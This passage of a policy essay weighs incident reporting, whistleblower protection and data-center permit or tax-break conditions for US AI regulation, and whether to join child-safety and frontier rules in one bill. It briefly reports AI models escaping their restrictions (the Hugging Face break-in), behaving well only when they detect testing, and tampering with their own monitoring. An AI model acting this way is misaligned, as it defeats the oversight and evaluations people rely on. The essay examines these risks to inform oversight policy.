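Approval has other weaknesses. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and a certificate could give parents more confidence than the evidence justifies. A regulator also can't withdraw an open-weight model that it approved by mistake.

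### One place to report failures

Parents and safety researchers both need a public body that receives reports of AI incidents and can investigate them. Parents want someone to act when a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, and researchers want to know when a model escapes its restrictions.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Helen Toner wrote in Fortune (2026) that none of the existing policies on frontier models would have required anyone to tell the public or the government. A duty on developers to report incidents works only if they notice them. Porcaro (2026) writes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Victims therefore need a way to report incidents too.

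On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force told developers that they "must immediately disclose" incidents, but Eastland reports that it did not specify the consequences. A House bill from June would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Warner's bill would set up a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents.

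Aviation has a well-tested system for reporting incidents. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes names before sharing the reports with the aviation regulator. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so pilots have less reason to fear reporting to it.

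The rules for medical devices offer a better definition of an incident. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Patients and doctors can report problems voluntarily. A similar rule for AI would close the gap in SB 53 that let the Hugging Face break-in go unreported, because an AI's escape could count as an incident even if it injured nobody.

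A single channel for reporting AI incidents would need separate queues for harm to users and loss of control. Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week. If one in 1,000 of them became the subject of a report, the office running the channel would receive 1,200 reports a week, and a warning about a model tampering with its own monitoring could go unread. Specialists should see reports about loss of control within hours. A shared database would still be useful, because the same flaw, such as sycophancy, may appear in both queues.

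Employees are often the only people who can report on how AI companies use their own systems internally. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would protect workers who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a substantial danger to public health, public safety or national security. That could cover reports that a company suppressed a study of suicidal users or skipped a security test. But legal protection doesn't guarantee a whistleblower another job in a small industry, and some people will stay silent.

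Reporting also conflicts with Weil's proposal. If admitting to a near miss could cost $10 billion, a developer's lawyers will advise it to say as little as possible. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach of offering immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. But full immunity would leave families of harmed children without compensation.

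A compromise would let victims sue over the event, keep the developer's report out of evidence, and punish concealment heavily. American law already does something similar for plane crashes. It bars the official investigators' report from lawsuits for damages.

### Safety conditions in data center permits

A town that can refuse a data center could, in principle, approve it on condition that the developer reports its computing power or publishes a safety plan. No American town appears to have done this, but higher levels of government have set partial precedents.

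The EU requires data centers above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use each year, but not which AI models they train. An order by President Biden in October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about very large computing clusters. A second Biden order, in January 2025, offered federal land for AI data centers and expected the companies to meet security standards and cooperate with government evaluations of their models. President Trump revoked both orders in 2025. The second order came closest to serving both concerns, and it relied on the government's power as a landowner.

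A town could learn something from electricity use alone. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A 100-megawatt site would hold about 71,000 chips and reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, in

10^26 ÷ (71,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.5 million seconds,

or about 41 days. A 25-megawatt site would need more than five months. These figures show whether a site *could* train a frontier model. They can't show whether it does, and the owner may not know either if it rents the building to someone else.

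Judging a safety plan is much harder, and a planning board that normally deals with drainage and parking can't do it. It is also doubtful that the board has the legal power to try. Local governments can generally regulate the effects of a particular land use, such as noise and traffic, but a pathogen that someone might design with a model trained there would hardly count as one. The FRONTIER Act's limits on new state duties would probably apply to towns as well, since towns get their powers from the states.

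The tax breaks that states give data centers, worth billions of dollars in Texas alone, are a better tool. A state could offer an exemption only to companies that report their computing capacity to a state AI office and allow outside testing. Because companies could decline the exemption, these conditions would be easier to defend in court but also easier to avoid. They would not lower electricity bills, so the state would have to add conditions on power costs and noise to satisfy residents.

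### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Grievance it answers | Driver it affects | Covers internal use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Chatbot harm, fraud, hacking | Weak safeguards | Only after someone outside is harmed | A developer can't pay for a catastrophe |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The same, with larger awards | Misaligned or dangerous models | Only after someone outside is harmed | Needs frequent warnings and willing plaintiffs |
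| Testing and approval | Unsafe products for children | Dangerous capabilities, misalignment | Only if the law says so | Models may recognise tests |
| Incident reporting | Companies that hide or ignore harm | Loss of control, weak security | Yes, if near misses count | Developers may not notice or admit failures |
| Whistleblower protection | Distrust of AI companies | Drivers that staff can see | Yes | Depends on someone speaking up |
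| Conditions on permits or tax breaks | Data centers that give little back | Hidden growth in computing power | Partly | Towns lack expertise and probably legal power |

Reporting and whistleblower protection look like the best value because they cost less than the other policies and can cover developers' internal use of AI even while people disagree about how dangerous AI is. But they don't themselves stop a developer from doing something dangerous, so someone else must have the power to act on what they reveal.

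### Whether to put both aims in one bill

A combined bill is attractive because parents and unions could supply the votes for frontier rules that few people campaign for. Everyday cases would also give the new agency regular work. If it dealt only with catastrophes, it might have little to show for years and lose its budget before it was needed.

But a bill that combines two rules also combines their opponents. Suppose 75 of 100 senators support a chatbot rule and 55 support a frontier rule. Between 30 and 55 support both, depending on how the two groups overlap. To reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, the combined bill must therefore win over senators who dislike one rule but will accept it to get the other.

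They have no reason to accept that trade if the popular half can pass alone. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House passed its children's online safety package in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117. The package left out the duty of care, which senators considered essential. A few months later, senators discussed the same idea for frontier models. Their draft would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). It would also have overridden state laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). So the two causes can share a legal tool, but the House was willing to protect children without it.

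Legislators seem divided on whether to combine these issues in one bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act covers both AI and online platforms, and Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) calls it "sweeping". Trahan, by contrast, put liability in a draft separate from the FRONTIER Act. On the day Trahan released it, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

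Supporters of frontier rules could refuse to pass the children's bill until those rules are attached to it. That would delay protection for children who need it now, and parents' groups would probably not forgive it.

Separate bills that rely on the same institution look more promising. A chatbot law could create a reporting office and authorise it to accept reports about any serious AI failure, including one inside a laboratory. The clause would be short, and few parents would object to it. AI companies would probably notice it, but to oppose it they would have to explain why an office that takes reports about dangerous chatbots shouldn't also take them about models that escape their developers' control.
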